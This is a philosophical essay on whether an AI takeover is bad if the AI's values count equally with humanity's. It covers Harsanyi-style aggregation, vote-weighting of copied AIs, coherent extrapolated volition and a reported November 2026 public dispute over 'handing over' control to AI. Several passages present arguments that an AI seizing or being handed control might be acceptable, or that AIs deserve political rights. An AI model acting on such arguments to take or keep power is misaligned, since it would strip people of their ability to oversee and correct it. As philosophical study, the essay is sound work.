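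This rule limits the copies' influence but doesn't make them matter less in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. So if torturing the original AI would be wrong, torturing the six-trillionth copy would be just as wrong, even though it has almost no say in who runs the galaxy.

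Deciding how to share out votes doesn't settle how to share out resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes equally to humans and digital minds. As the digital minds multiplied, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If each month counts equally, the energy should go to the digital minds, even though the humans would starve.

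Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary", and they list rapid copying as one way digital minds could have such strong claims to resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses one being that could outweigh us because it gains so much from each resource with many ordinary beings that could outweigh us together. The distinction is a good one, because most people would save ten strangers rather than one but would be much less willing to sacrifice ten people to a single creature with an enormous capacity for joy. Ten trillion identical AIs would be many beings with only one point of view. Their number is a good reason to care about their suffering, but a poor reason to think that a goal they share, such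 as making paperclips, is ten trillion times as important as it would be if only one AI held it.

### Agents that the choice creates or kills

The last row of the table favours the AI because everyone who disagreed with it is dead. A rule that produces this result can't be right, because it would also let a dictator gain unanimous support by murdering everyone except his admirers. People's wishes also still matter to some degree after they die, as when we carry out a will. So anyone who wants to count actual agents equally should count the people the takeover would kill.

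Agents that a choice creates are harder to deal with. If we count everyone who ever exists, which agents are actual depends on what we choose. Suppose that 20 trillion more humans will live if people keep control, and that 10 trillion AIs will exist if the AI takes over. Nearly all actual agents will be humans who favour H in the first case, and AIs that favour R in the second. Each future is therefore better when the values of those who would live in it count equally, so the rule favours whichever future comes about and gives no guidance beforehand.

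Only one of the two populations, 20 trillion future humans or ten trillion AIs, will ever exist. If we added them together and let the humans outvote the AIs, we would be counting merely possible agents, whom Tomasik's option was supposed to leave out.

The remaining option is to count only the agents who exist when someone makes the choice. This resembles what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which morality is concerned with making people happy rather than with creating more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to spare future generations the effects of climate change. They think a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight but still gives new people some, would have wider appeal.

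Under a strict version, the result would also change with the population. Eight billion humans would outvote a single AI, but if the AI made enough copies of itself before deciding, the copies would outvote the humans. The most defensible rule is probably to fix the list of voters before anyone starts copying or killing, and to provide separately for the interests of those who come later. Under that rule, H beats R by a wide margin unless a large share of humanity would prefer the AI's future.

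### Harsanyi's theorem

The points used so far make the step from first place to second equal to the step from second to third. Real preferences aren't so evenly spaced, but we can measure the spacing with gambles. Suppose the AI would be equally content with H for certain or with a 10% chance of R and a 90% chance of X. If we set its utility for X at 0 and for R at 1, its utility for H must be 0.1. Economists call the result a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out the conditions under which an agent's choices fit one.

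The economist John Harsanyi asked how a group should combine such functions. His answer appeared in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and needs three assumptions:

1. Each individual chooses between gambles by expected utility.
2. The group, or an outside observer judging on its behalf, does so too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

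It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. With one human and one AI, it has the form

*W* = *a* × *u*(human) + *b* × *u*(AI),

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

The main step of the proof compares a compromise worth ½ to each of the human and the AI with a fair coin toss between two futures, one worth 1 to the human and 0 to the AI, and the other worth 0 to the human and 1 to the AI. The toss also has an expected utility of ½ for each of them, so both are indifferent between it and the compromise. The third assumption then requires the group to be indifferent too. The second assumption implies that the group values the toss at the average of the values it gives the two futures, so it must value the compromise at that average as well. The same argument applies to coins with any bias and groups of any size, and only weighted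 sums satisfy it in every case.

For example, multiplying the utilities and taking the square root would make the compromise worth ½ and the coin toss worth 0. The group would then prefer the compromise even though none of its members cared which they got.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights *a* and *b*, which could be 1 and 1, 1 and a million, or 1 and 0. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi's 1955 version used the assumption about indifference, which by itself permits even a negative weight, so that frustrating the AI would be good for its own sake. Requiring the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer rules out negative weights, but it doesn't make the weights equal. As *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* puts it, everyone gets a vote but some people's votes may count for more. Anyone who wants equal weights can add equality as a fourth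 assumption, but then they can't use the theorem to argue for equality.

Harsanyi thought he could get equality another way, by defining a person's moral preferences as the ones she would have if she ignored her own position and had an equal chance of being anyone. She would then choose whatever maximised the average utility of everybody in the society. But she has to know who is in the society. If it contains eight billion humans and one AI, she is almost certain to be human. If there are ten trillion copies of the AI, she has only about one chance in 1,250 of being human, and it would be rational for her to prefer a world that gives the copies what they want, such as paperclips.

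The choice between average and total utility can also matter. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that maximising one is the same as maximising the other as long as the number of individuals stays fixed, but a takeover changes that number. Suppose eight billion people would each get a utility of 1 in their preferred future, and ten trillion AIs would each get 1 in theirs. If we count only those who live in each future, the total is 1,250 times as high in the AIs' future, while the averages are the same.

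Another dispute about the theorem matters less here. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with wellbeing, so the sum of people's utilities need not measure their total wellbeing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Tomasik's option doesn't need that connection, because it is about what agents value, which may have little to do with their own welfare, but it does need a common unit for different agents' preferences.

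### Who wants it more?

An agent's choices don't determine the size of its utilities. If we multiply all the AI's utilities by a thousand, it still prefers the same futures and takes the same gambles, but its preferences count a thousand times as much when we add up everyone's utilities. Equal weighting is therefore well defined only once we have put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

Harsanyi thinks we make such comparisons all the time. In his example, a man can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. He needs to compare how much better off each friend would be with the ticket than without it, but he doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall. Anyone who adds up utilities also needs to compare only these differences.

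Harsanyi thinks the man can do this because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Two people get different utility from the same situation because their genes, upbringing and experiences differ. If we knew all these facts and the laws, we could work out how much utility each person would get. In practice we have to estimate, and Harsanyi expects us to make significant mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. He also describes a harder case, a group of people who claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy. He may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

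A rogue AI would be far harder to judge than those art lovers. They have human nervous systems, and we can watch them enjoy other things. We have no reason to expect the laws that describe human satisfaction to apply to a paperclip maximiser. It might tell us that it wants paperclips a billion times more than any mother wants her child to live, but without a common unit we can't tell what would make that true.

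Some philosophers have therefore looked for a scale that uses only the structure of each agent's preferences. The simplest method sets every agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Suppose that, each on their own scale, people rate H at 10, R at 1 and X at 0, and the AI rates R at 10, H at 1 and X at 0. Dividing the ratings by ten and adding them gives H and R 1.1 each, which is Tomasik's tie.

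Suppose someone points out a fourth possible future, T, in which everyone suffers endless torture. People rate it at −90, and the AI rates it at 0 because it contains no paperclips.

| | H | R | X | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1.1** | **1.91** | **0.9** | **0** |

R now wins easily, although nobody's opinion of H or R has changed and nobody wants T. People's scale has to include torture, so their preference for H over R takes up only a small part of it. For the AI, nothing is worse than a lack of paperclips, so its preference for R keeps nearly its full size. People's preference therefore counts for less because they have something to dread, which is a strange way to treat them equally. Giving every utility function the same variance instead of the same range hardly helps here, because people's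 preference for H over R still counts for only about a tenth as much as the AI's preference for R over H.

Shulman and Bostrom raise three more general objections to such methods. A very simple system, such as a digital thermostat, may get as much say as a complex mind. The methods also ignore the emotional signs we normally use to judge how much somebody wants something. Powerful agents have little reason to accept the methods, since they give an agent that could do well on its own the same weight as one that couldn't.

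They also consider setting the weights by bargaining, so that each agent gets what it could have negotiated. This would stop an agent from gaining influence just by having intense desires. But they warn that bargaining comes perilously close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help those with nothing to bargain with. After a takeover the AI would have all the power, so humans would get a weight of roughly zero.

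Digital minds could also have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Its preference would not affect the choice between H, R and X, because all three contain enough stars. But if satisfied preferences add value wherever they occur, the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with minds that want fourteen stars. This is another reason to separate the question of whose existing values count from the question of which new agents to create.

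### A future that both sides would accept

Even if a common scale and one vote each produce a tie between H and R, humans and the AI could divide resources instead. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and digital super-beneficiaries. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to the digital minds, and the third gives 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the third is about 99.99% as good as the second for someone who wants the most total welfare. It may also be at least 90% as good as the first by ordinary human standards, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% of the total an astronomical fortune.

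The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose each side gives its preferred policy a utility of 1 and the other side's policy 0. Then either extreme scores 1 in total, and the compromise scores nearly 1.9 (about 0.9 + 0.9999). A person who gave equal weight to both sides would be indifferent between the extremes, as Tomasik says, but would strongly prefer the compromise to either. She would therefore have a good reason to oppose a takeover that left people nothing, and also a reason to object if humans kept every galaxy for themselves.

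Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make such an arrangement last once one side can overpower the other. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that are content with their lives and want to uphold the agreement. That might work for AIs that people design carefully, but a rogue AI that had already taken over and cared only about paperclips would take back the 0.01%.

### Whose volition?

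The best-known proposal for giving many people a say in what a powerful AI does is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). As Carlsmith summarises it, the AI would do what currently existing humans would want it to do if they were idealised, to the extent that they would then want the same things. Idealised here means, roughly, knowing more and having thought for longer.

Yudkowsky imagined a team of programmers who could have imposed their own idealised values on the future, and argued that they should include everyone else's. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's reasons included fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would want others to act in your place. Carlsmith asks why these reasons should apply only to humans. Suppose that when the programmers decide, the world already contains many AIs that matter morally, are at least as intelligent as people, and have very different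 values. Excluding them because they aren't human is speciesism. It is more principled to exclude them on the grounds that including them would make the future worse by our standards, but the same argument would exclude many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

The philosopher Adrià Moret's version, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (2023), includes all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. This avoids the charge of speciesism but makes two of the earlier problems worse. Insects far outnumber people, so if they are sentient, counting every being equally would let insects' interests determine the outcome, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give a beetle's interests against a person's. It is also unclear what a beetle would want if it knew more and thought for longer, or whether the result would still be a beetle's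 wish.

A sentience test would exclude a rogue AI that felt nothing, but Tomasik's option would include it because it still has values. Carlsmith is unusually open to respecting agents that may not be sentient. He imagines aliens who study human minds and conclude that we lack whatever property they think matters. We would hope they hesitated before ignoring our wishes. But he agrees that thermostats shouldn't get a vote, and his tentative test combines how much of an agent something is, how sophisticated its thinking is and whether it could have been a good partner to cooperate with.

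Coherent extrapolated volition differs from a sum because it depends on agreement. If the rogue AI in the example had a say alongside humans, they would agree only that gravel (X) is worst, so the process would avoid X but not choose between H and R. Adding ten trillion copies of the AI would not change this, since they would still disagree with the humans. Requiring agreement therefore supports Tomasik's conclusion better than counting does, but it also lets a single dissenter block almost anything, including the future that everyone else wants.

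*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, recommends using a sum instead. It argues that an AI acting for everyone should satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, and that we should probably give up any other wish that conflicts with them, such as a concern for equality. This conclusion is too hasty, because the assumptions conflict with a common intuition about fairness. Suppose H and R get the same total. Harsanyi's assumptions then imply that tossing a coin between them is no better than handing everything to one side, yet most people would think the toss fairer. That intuition may be mistaken, but it is at least as widespread as the view that groups should obey expected utility theory.

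### Leaving other agents alone

All these methods select the future that best fits what every agent wants. In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that much of ordinary ethics instead handles disagreement by defining what belongs to each person, forbidding others to kill, rob or enslave them, and otherwise mostly letting them do as they like. He associates this approach with liberalism in the sense political philosophers use, and calls a preference about what others do with their own things a "meddling preference".

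He imagines a sect of humans who want above all to make paperclips. They are kind and honest, they pay for their wire, and they keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. Their neighbours might think this a waste of a garden, but by liberal standards it's none of the neighbours' business. Someone who added up preferences would have to consider how strongly the neighbours felt, and if enough of them hated the boxes, the sect would have to remove them.

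The difference matters more if you are the person with the garden. Suppose ten trillion AIs want to melt down your house for wire, and you want to live in it. If each AI has one vote, you lose. You might still lose if they shared one vote, because putting preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 could make theirs look stronger than yours. On Carlsmith's view, the house is yours however many AIs want it.

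Boundaries also make the way a future comes about relevant, which comparing H and R by their contents ignores. Carlsmith then supposes that the sect is cleverer and better organised than everyone else. Through fair trade and hard work, its members come to own most of the world, and most of the galaxies that humanity later settles become paperclips. Everyone else lives safely and happily on a share that is huge by today's standards. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste of potential, but he thinks it is a very different kind of loss from being murdered and robbed, and one that doesn't justify violence in the same way.

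A rogue AI's takeover violates such boundaries, especially if it kills everyone. So people could object to it even if they had agreed to give its values the same weight as their own. They would object just as strongly to human invaders, even ones who shared their taste in art. They could also object while still giving the AI's claims some weight. Carlsmith thinks that we should help agents with different values, on their own terms, when doing so takes few resources, and that a man who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers should mostly leave it alone.

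This approach has difficulties too. Somebody has to decide what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a settled theory. He asks, for example, whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor agents who want staples. Some private conduct is also plainly intolerable. People may not torture their children at home, and Carlsmith says they shouldn't be allowed to torture digital minds on a home computer either. He accepts that drawing these lines requires values that not every agent shares. A sadist would draw them differently, and counting every agent's actual values equally would include the sadist's.

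Distant galaxies belong to nobody yet, so a rule against taking other people's things does little to settle who should have them. Carlsmith compares a dispute over them to a race between two countries to settle empty land. He also warns that even if everyone respects each other's property, the future could contain no love, joy or beauty. To prevent that, some of the agents with power would have to care enough about those things to use their own share of the universe to sustain them.

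## What follows if one actual agent's values are the standard?

Tomasik's last option is to judge by the values of one actual agent, and he uses his own. This avoids having to weigh or count different agents' values, but somebody still has to choose the agent. The obvious candidates are the person doing the judging, humanity considered as one agent, whoever builds or uses the AI, and the AI itself.

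### Four candidates

Judging by your own values needn't be selfish. A nurse who wants strangers to recover is using her own values when she condemns an AI that would let them die. People who choose some other standard also rely on their own values to choose it. If Anna judges by whatever most people want, she presumably does so because she cares about fairness or keeping the peace, and she would reconsider if most people came to want a massacre.

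Humanity is a less selfish-sounding choice, but it may not have a consistent set of preferences. Suppose there are three possible futures: people settle the galaxy, stay on Earth, or live as software. A third of humanity prefers them in that order. Another third ranks them Earth, software, galaxy, and the rest rank them software, galaxy, Earth. Two thirds then prefer the galaxy to Earth, two thirds prefer Earth to software, and two thirds prefer software to the galaxy. If people vote on two futures first and then pit the winner against the third, the future they leave until last always wins. An AI with orders to do what humanity wants would also need orders about how to count. (Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition tries to avoid this by acting only where people's idealised wishes agree.)

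Still, everyone in this example might prefer any of the three futures to being killed for raw materials. So most takeovers can be bad by humanity's values even if those values are too indefinite to determine how a galaxy should be run.

An obedient AI serves whoever gives it orders, so in practice the standard could be the values of its developer or user. These can conflict, as when a user wants help with something the developer has forbidden, and both can differ from what everyone else wants. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* mentions that Anthropic and a non-profit once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help update the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, but objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice. If a developer's values were the standard, a world that its AI ran entirely for the company's founders might count as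 a complete success.

The fourth candidate is the AI's own values, and by that standard its takeover is good almost by definition. Hardly anyone adopts this standard directly. People who want to defer to a superintelligence usually expect it to be wiser than they are about things they already care about, such as justice or happiness. They are still judging it by their own values, and would want to stop deferring to it if it turned out to care only about making paperclips.

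### "Because they are mine"

A person can say that she judges by her own values because they are hers. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it. "He is my son" gives a father a reason to pay for the boy's piano lessons, but gives the neighbours none. "He is drowning" is an agent-neutral reason, because it gives anyone nearby a reason to help.

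The AI can also say "because they are mine" about its values, but this would be a serious objection only if the disagreement were about facts. If one engineer says that a bridge will hold because that is his opinion, and another says it will fall because that is hers, neither has given a reason and one of them is wrong. Two agents can have conflicting aims without either being wrong, as with the two speakers who each want their own language to survive. The rule that every agent should act on its own values is therefore consistent, even though it leads to conflict by giving the AI a reason to take over and people a reason to stop it.

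A reason that rests only on one agent's values can't persuade anyone who doesn't share them. Suppose two boys are drowning and a lifeguard has one lifebelt. A mother who shouts "save mine" has told him what she wants, but the other mother wants the same for her son. If she shouts that her boy is smaller and tiring faster, she may convince him, because he cares about saving whoever is in most danger. People arguing with a paperclip maximiser would have no shared concern like this to appeal to, so they would have to offer it paperclips or try to stop it by force.

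"Because they are mine" is also slightly misleading about what people care about. The mother who would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her children would do so because she wants them to live well, and the pill would do nothing for them. If she instead wanted her values satisfied *whatever they were*, she should take the pill as long as it left her with some wish that was certain to come true, such as a wish for a heap of gravel. She is the one defending the children because they are hers, but she would gladly accept help from a stranger, or from an AI, that also wanted them to live well.

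### Other people as paperclippers

Robin Hanson has asked whether ordinary future humans, left to themselves, would also have values too different from ours to trust. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* extends this worry to people alive today. If values only slightly different from your own would lead to a worthless future when optimised to an extreme, you have reason to distrust other people with that much power, as well as AIs.

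The argument from Goodhart's law isn't limited to machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy experiences that aren't real. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of worthless futures. If these friends would still accept such futures after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclippers, even though they are nice people.

He also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city center and end in different towns. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity. But Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religion might fill it with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing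 suffering, often read the same blogs and think in much the same way. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would aim for as much bliss as possible and negative utilitarians for nothingness.

The resemblance between human minds is only a weak reason to expect their values to agree. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messy collections of conflicting drives, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this describes people too. Yudkowsky says reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its utility function, which also applies to humans as well as AIs. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define it slightly differently, and then each would regard the others' perfect universe as a waste.

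If you follow this reasoning to its end, you can trust only yourself, and you can't trust your future self for long, because a book or a love affair might change what you value. Carlsmith calls this refusal to trust anything beyond one's own control, including other people, the deeper atheism. He doesn't hold this view, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer.

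Whether someone can consistently trust other humans but not AIs depends on *how* fragile value is. Yudkowsky has imagined a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness that loses value as its bytes change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another human's values differ from yours in ten of these bytes and an AI's differ in 500.

| Value lost with each changed byte | What you get from the human's ideal future | What you get from the AI's |
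|---|---|---|
| Half of what remains | about 0.1% | practically nothing |
| 1% of what remains | about 90% | about 0.7% |
| 0.01% of what remains | about 99.9% | about 95% |

The first row implies that no one should be trusted with control, and the last that almost anyone would be tolerable. Only the middle row supports the usual position, that a human in charge would be fine and an AI would be a catastrophe. That position may well be right, but it requires value to be moderately fragile or the gap between human and AI values to be very large. Arguing that value is as fragile as possible therefore undermines the position.

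Some people who worry about AI have little patience for debates over whose values should win. They say everyone is about to die, so arguing about that is like fighting over a poisoned banana. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this view and agrees that people sometimes have to put their differences aside. But the objection applies only to an AI that would kill everyone. It doesn't help decide what a controlled AI should do, or who should control it.

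### Would people agree in the end?

The most hopeful reply is that human values would converge after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they conclude that we shouldn't expect most people to come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. Much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, so it is weak evidence of what people would do with galaxies. And if there is no correct moral view, people who start with different values have even less reason to converge.

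Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a smaller number of people reaching the right view and then trading with everyone else. Trade can help a lot when people want different things. Suppose preservers and expanders have equal claims on 100 galaxies. The preservers want the ten nearest galaxies left wild and value each of these at 10 points. The expanders want as many happy minds as possible and value every galaxy they can use at 1 point. If each group gets half of the near galaxies and half of the distant ones, both score 50. If the preservers swap their distant galaxies for the expanders' near ones, the preservers score 100 and the expanders score 90. If a coin toss instead gave one group all 100 galaxies, each group's expected score would be only 50.

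So people with different values can get most of what they want as long as they share power. The gain disappears if each group wants to fill every galaxy with its own kind of happiness and the two kinds are incompatible. Threats can do even more damage. Suppose the expanders could fill one distant galaxy with something the preservers rate at −60. The preservers would give up five of their ten near galaxies, losing 50 points, to prevent it. *Convergence and Compromise* treats threats like this as a serious obstacle to a good future, because a few people willing to make them could cause a large loss.

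Sharing power also makes it more likely that somebody with good values has some of it. If one person in a hundred would use power well, a dictator chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them. If 1,000 people chosen at random share power, the chance that none of them would use it well is less than one in 20,000. The good minority would control only a small share of resources, but could trade for what it cared about most.

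Carlsmith reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. He argues that people have always had different utility functions and have still managed to live together, partly because laws and rivals stop any one of them from ruling everybody. The trouble with a rogue AI may therefore be that nothing can check its power, more than that its values are inhuman. He warns against being too reassured by this, because powerful AIs might remove those checks, and agents with decent values need enough power to protect themselves.

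A reader commenting on the essay accepts that people would fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them, but denies that adding powerful agents with different values always makes us worse off. If it did, the reader argues, population growth would be bad for each of us, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants than with eight billion. The reader thinks the same may hold for a world of 80 billion agents of human ability, nine tenths of them AIs, unless the AIs were warlike or formed an alliance against humans. The comparison is fair for AIs that live under the same laws as everyone else, but not for a rogue AI that could overpower humanity, because population growth has never added a person who could do that.

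### Would a human dictator be better?

If the danger lies in unchecked power, a person who used obedient AIs to seize the world might be as bad as a rogue AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that a human takeover could plausibly be worse. He expects an AI of roughly human ability to meet human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen human.

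One of his reasons is that people fall far short of their own standards, while current language models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Another is that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, and experience sometimes rewards them within a single lifetime, while developers can try not to reward them in an AI. Developers can also monitor what an AI does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

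Davidson admits that future AIs will spend a larger share of their training on profitable tasks and a smaller share on being helpful and harmless, which could make them less nice. A bigger difficulty is that AIs that seize the world are not a representative sample of all AIs. But the same applies to people, since those who try to seize the world are probably more ruthless and vain than average.

Human dictators have some advantages over a rogue AI. They usually love somebody, and they already value things like food and music. A dictator who controlled a galaxy might let billions of people live well because doing so would take almost none of his resources. He might also be vindictive, which an indifferent AI would not be. Suppose extinction scores 0, the best future scores 1, and a human dictator has a 70% chance of producing a fairly good future worth 0.5, a 25% chance of a poor one worth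 0.1, and a 5% chance of a cruel one worth −5. His expected score is 0.125. An AI that has a 25% chance of producing a future worth 0.5, and otherwise kills everyone, has the same expected score. If the chance of cruelty falls to 4% and the chance of a fairly good future rises to 71%, the dictator's score rises to 0.18 and he becomes the better bet.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates. The comparison still shows that being human is not enough to make an agent's values a good standard, because a dictator's takeover would advance one human's values and everyone else might have preferred a takeover by the AI.

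### The right to decide

Most people would refuse to be ruled by either the dictator or the AI, regardless of which had the better values, on the grounds that neither had any right to rule. A decision is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to make it, whether or not it is a good decision. If an accountant secretly moves a client's savings into a better fund, the client has grounds to complain despite ending up richer.

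This gives people a reason to oppose a takeover that doesn't depend on their values being better than the AI's, or on their agreeing with one another. The preservers and the expanders can both insist on having a say. It is also easier to defend in public than "because they are mine", since everyone who wants a say can accept it. But it isn't a neutral reason, because a paperclip maximiser places no value on consent and won't be persuaded by it either.

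### The handover dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 this became a public quarrel among the companies building the most capable AIs. They were arguing about a handover, in which people deliberately give an AI control over humanity's future, rather than a takeover against its builders' wishes. But most people have no part in building AI, and a handover they never agreed to might look to them much like a takeover.

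In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He expected an AI to end up ruling people permanently, and he hoped it would be kind. He would have preferred a different outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought this one much better than everyone dying. Other people she has met in San Francisco regard a handover to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

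Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, but her main objection would remain even if they could. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it. People might live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She bases her account of how common the view is largely on conversations, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier.

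Rival executives were already speaking against the idea. NDTV Profit quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman also said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

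On 25 November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, attributed such a view to people inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some employees associated with Dario Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

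Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reprints. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

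He distinguished governing the world from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and his views on automating those tasks are mixed. He thinks automation will often save lives, but that people may want to limit the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and may need to slow some uses to protect jobs. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as his own.

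The comparison with autocracy is strong because it would apply even to an AI with good values, one wiser and kinder than any parliament. But democracies often hand over decisions, for example when they let a central bank set interest rates, and few people call this autocracy. One important difference is that a parliament can take the power back. People could give an AI a great deal of authority if they could also withdraw it, but a rogue AI would have made sure they couldn't.

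Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also harder to maintain than he suggests. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, describes a company whose AIs do its research, negotiate its contracts and decide how to invest its money. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AIs. If the same thing happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce, and perhaps then of politics. Nobody would have voted for that outcome, and no owner would have had the right to decide it for everyone, even though each had the right to decide for his own company.

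Several critics doubted that Amodei's answer was complete or sincere. *The Straits Times* notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, including a prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will give orders to humans and other AIs. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. *Obsolete* argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether anyone should build such an AI, and that nobody voted to build one.

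Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more inclined to believe Amodei's denial. He finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and the Axios report uncharitable, since anyone who asks an AI to write code already leaves some decisions to it. His own criticism of the companies is that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to propose, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them work something out. The alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fail. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using well-aligned AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. The only plan Mowshowitz knows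 of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

His criticism is serious for anyone who relies on legitimacy, because a government can have every right to control an AI and still be unable to. Altman and Wang say what they oppose, but the remarks quoted here don't explain how people would stay in charge of systems much more capable than they are.

### What a legitimate decision could still get wrong

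Even a government that kept control would have to decide what to do with it. In a fair vote, all of humanity could choose to leave the galaxies empty, or to fill them with something that later generations would find dull or cruel. Voters would still need to argue about suffering, freedom and beauty, using their own values.

People might also vote to let an AI govern. If a large majority did so freely, Amodei's argument would no longer straightforwardly apply, because he wants to protect self-determination. One reply is that voters have no right to give away a power that their descendants will need. If 60% of people handed over control irreversibly, they would be deciding for the other 40% and for everyone born later. That is a good reason to require that any handover be reversible, but it holds only if legitimacy requires more than winning a vote.

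The hardest question is who belongs to the electorate. The case against autocracy is that people should have a say in how they are governed. If some AIs are moral patients, the same case applies to them, because people will be governing them. An essay in Forethought's newsletter responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that, if things continue as they are, far more digital minds could be disenfranchised, and more severely. Among other things, it proposes giving AIs basic political rights. It also argues that philosophically reflective AIs would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make appalling mistakes.

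The point about digital minds is a good reason to take their interests seriously, but not to let them rule alone. People could give AIs a vote and keep their own, although they would need a rule to stop the AIs from winning every election by copying themselves. The claim about moral questions is a separate argument, which Amodei rejects when supporters of autocracy make it.

Some moral patients, such as small children, don't have a vote, but adults still owe them food and protection. People could owe an AI something similar, such as not making it suffer, while they worked out whether it should have political rights. If only humans decided this, they would be ruling on the claims of beings who had no part in the decision, as all-male parliaments did when they debated whether women should vote.
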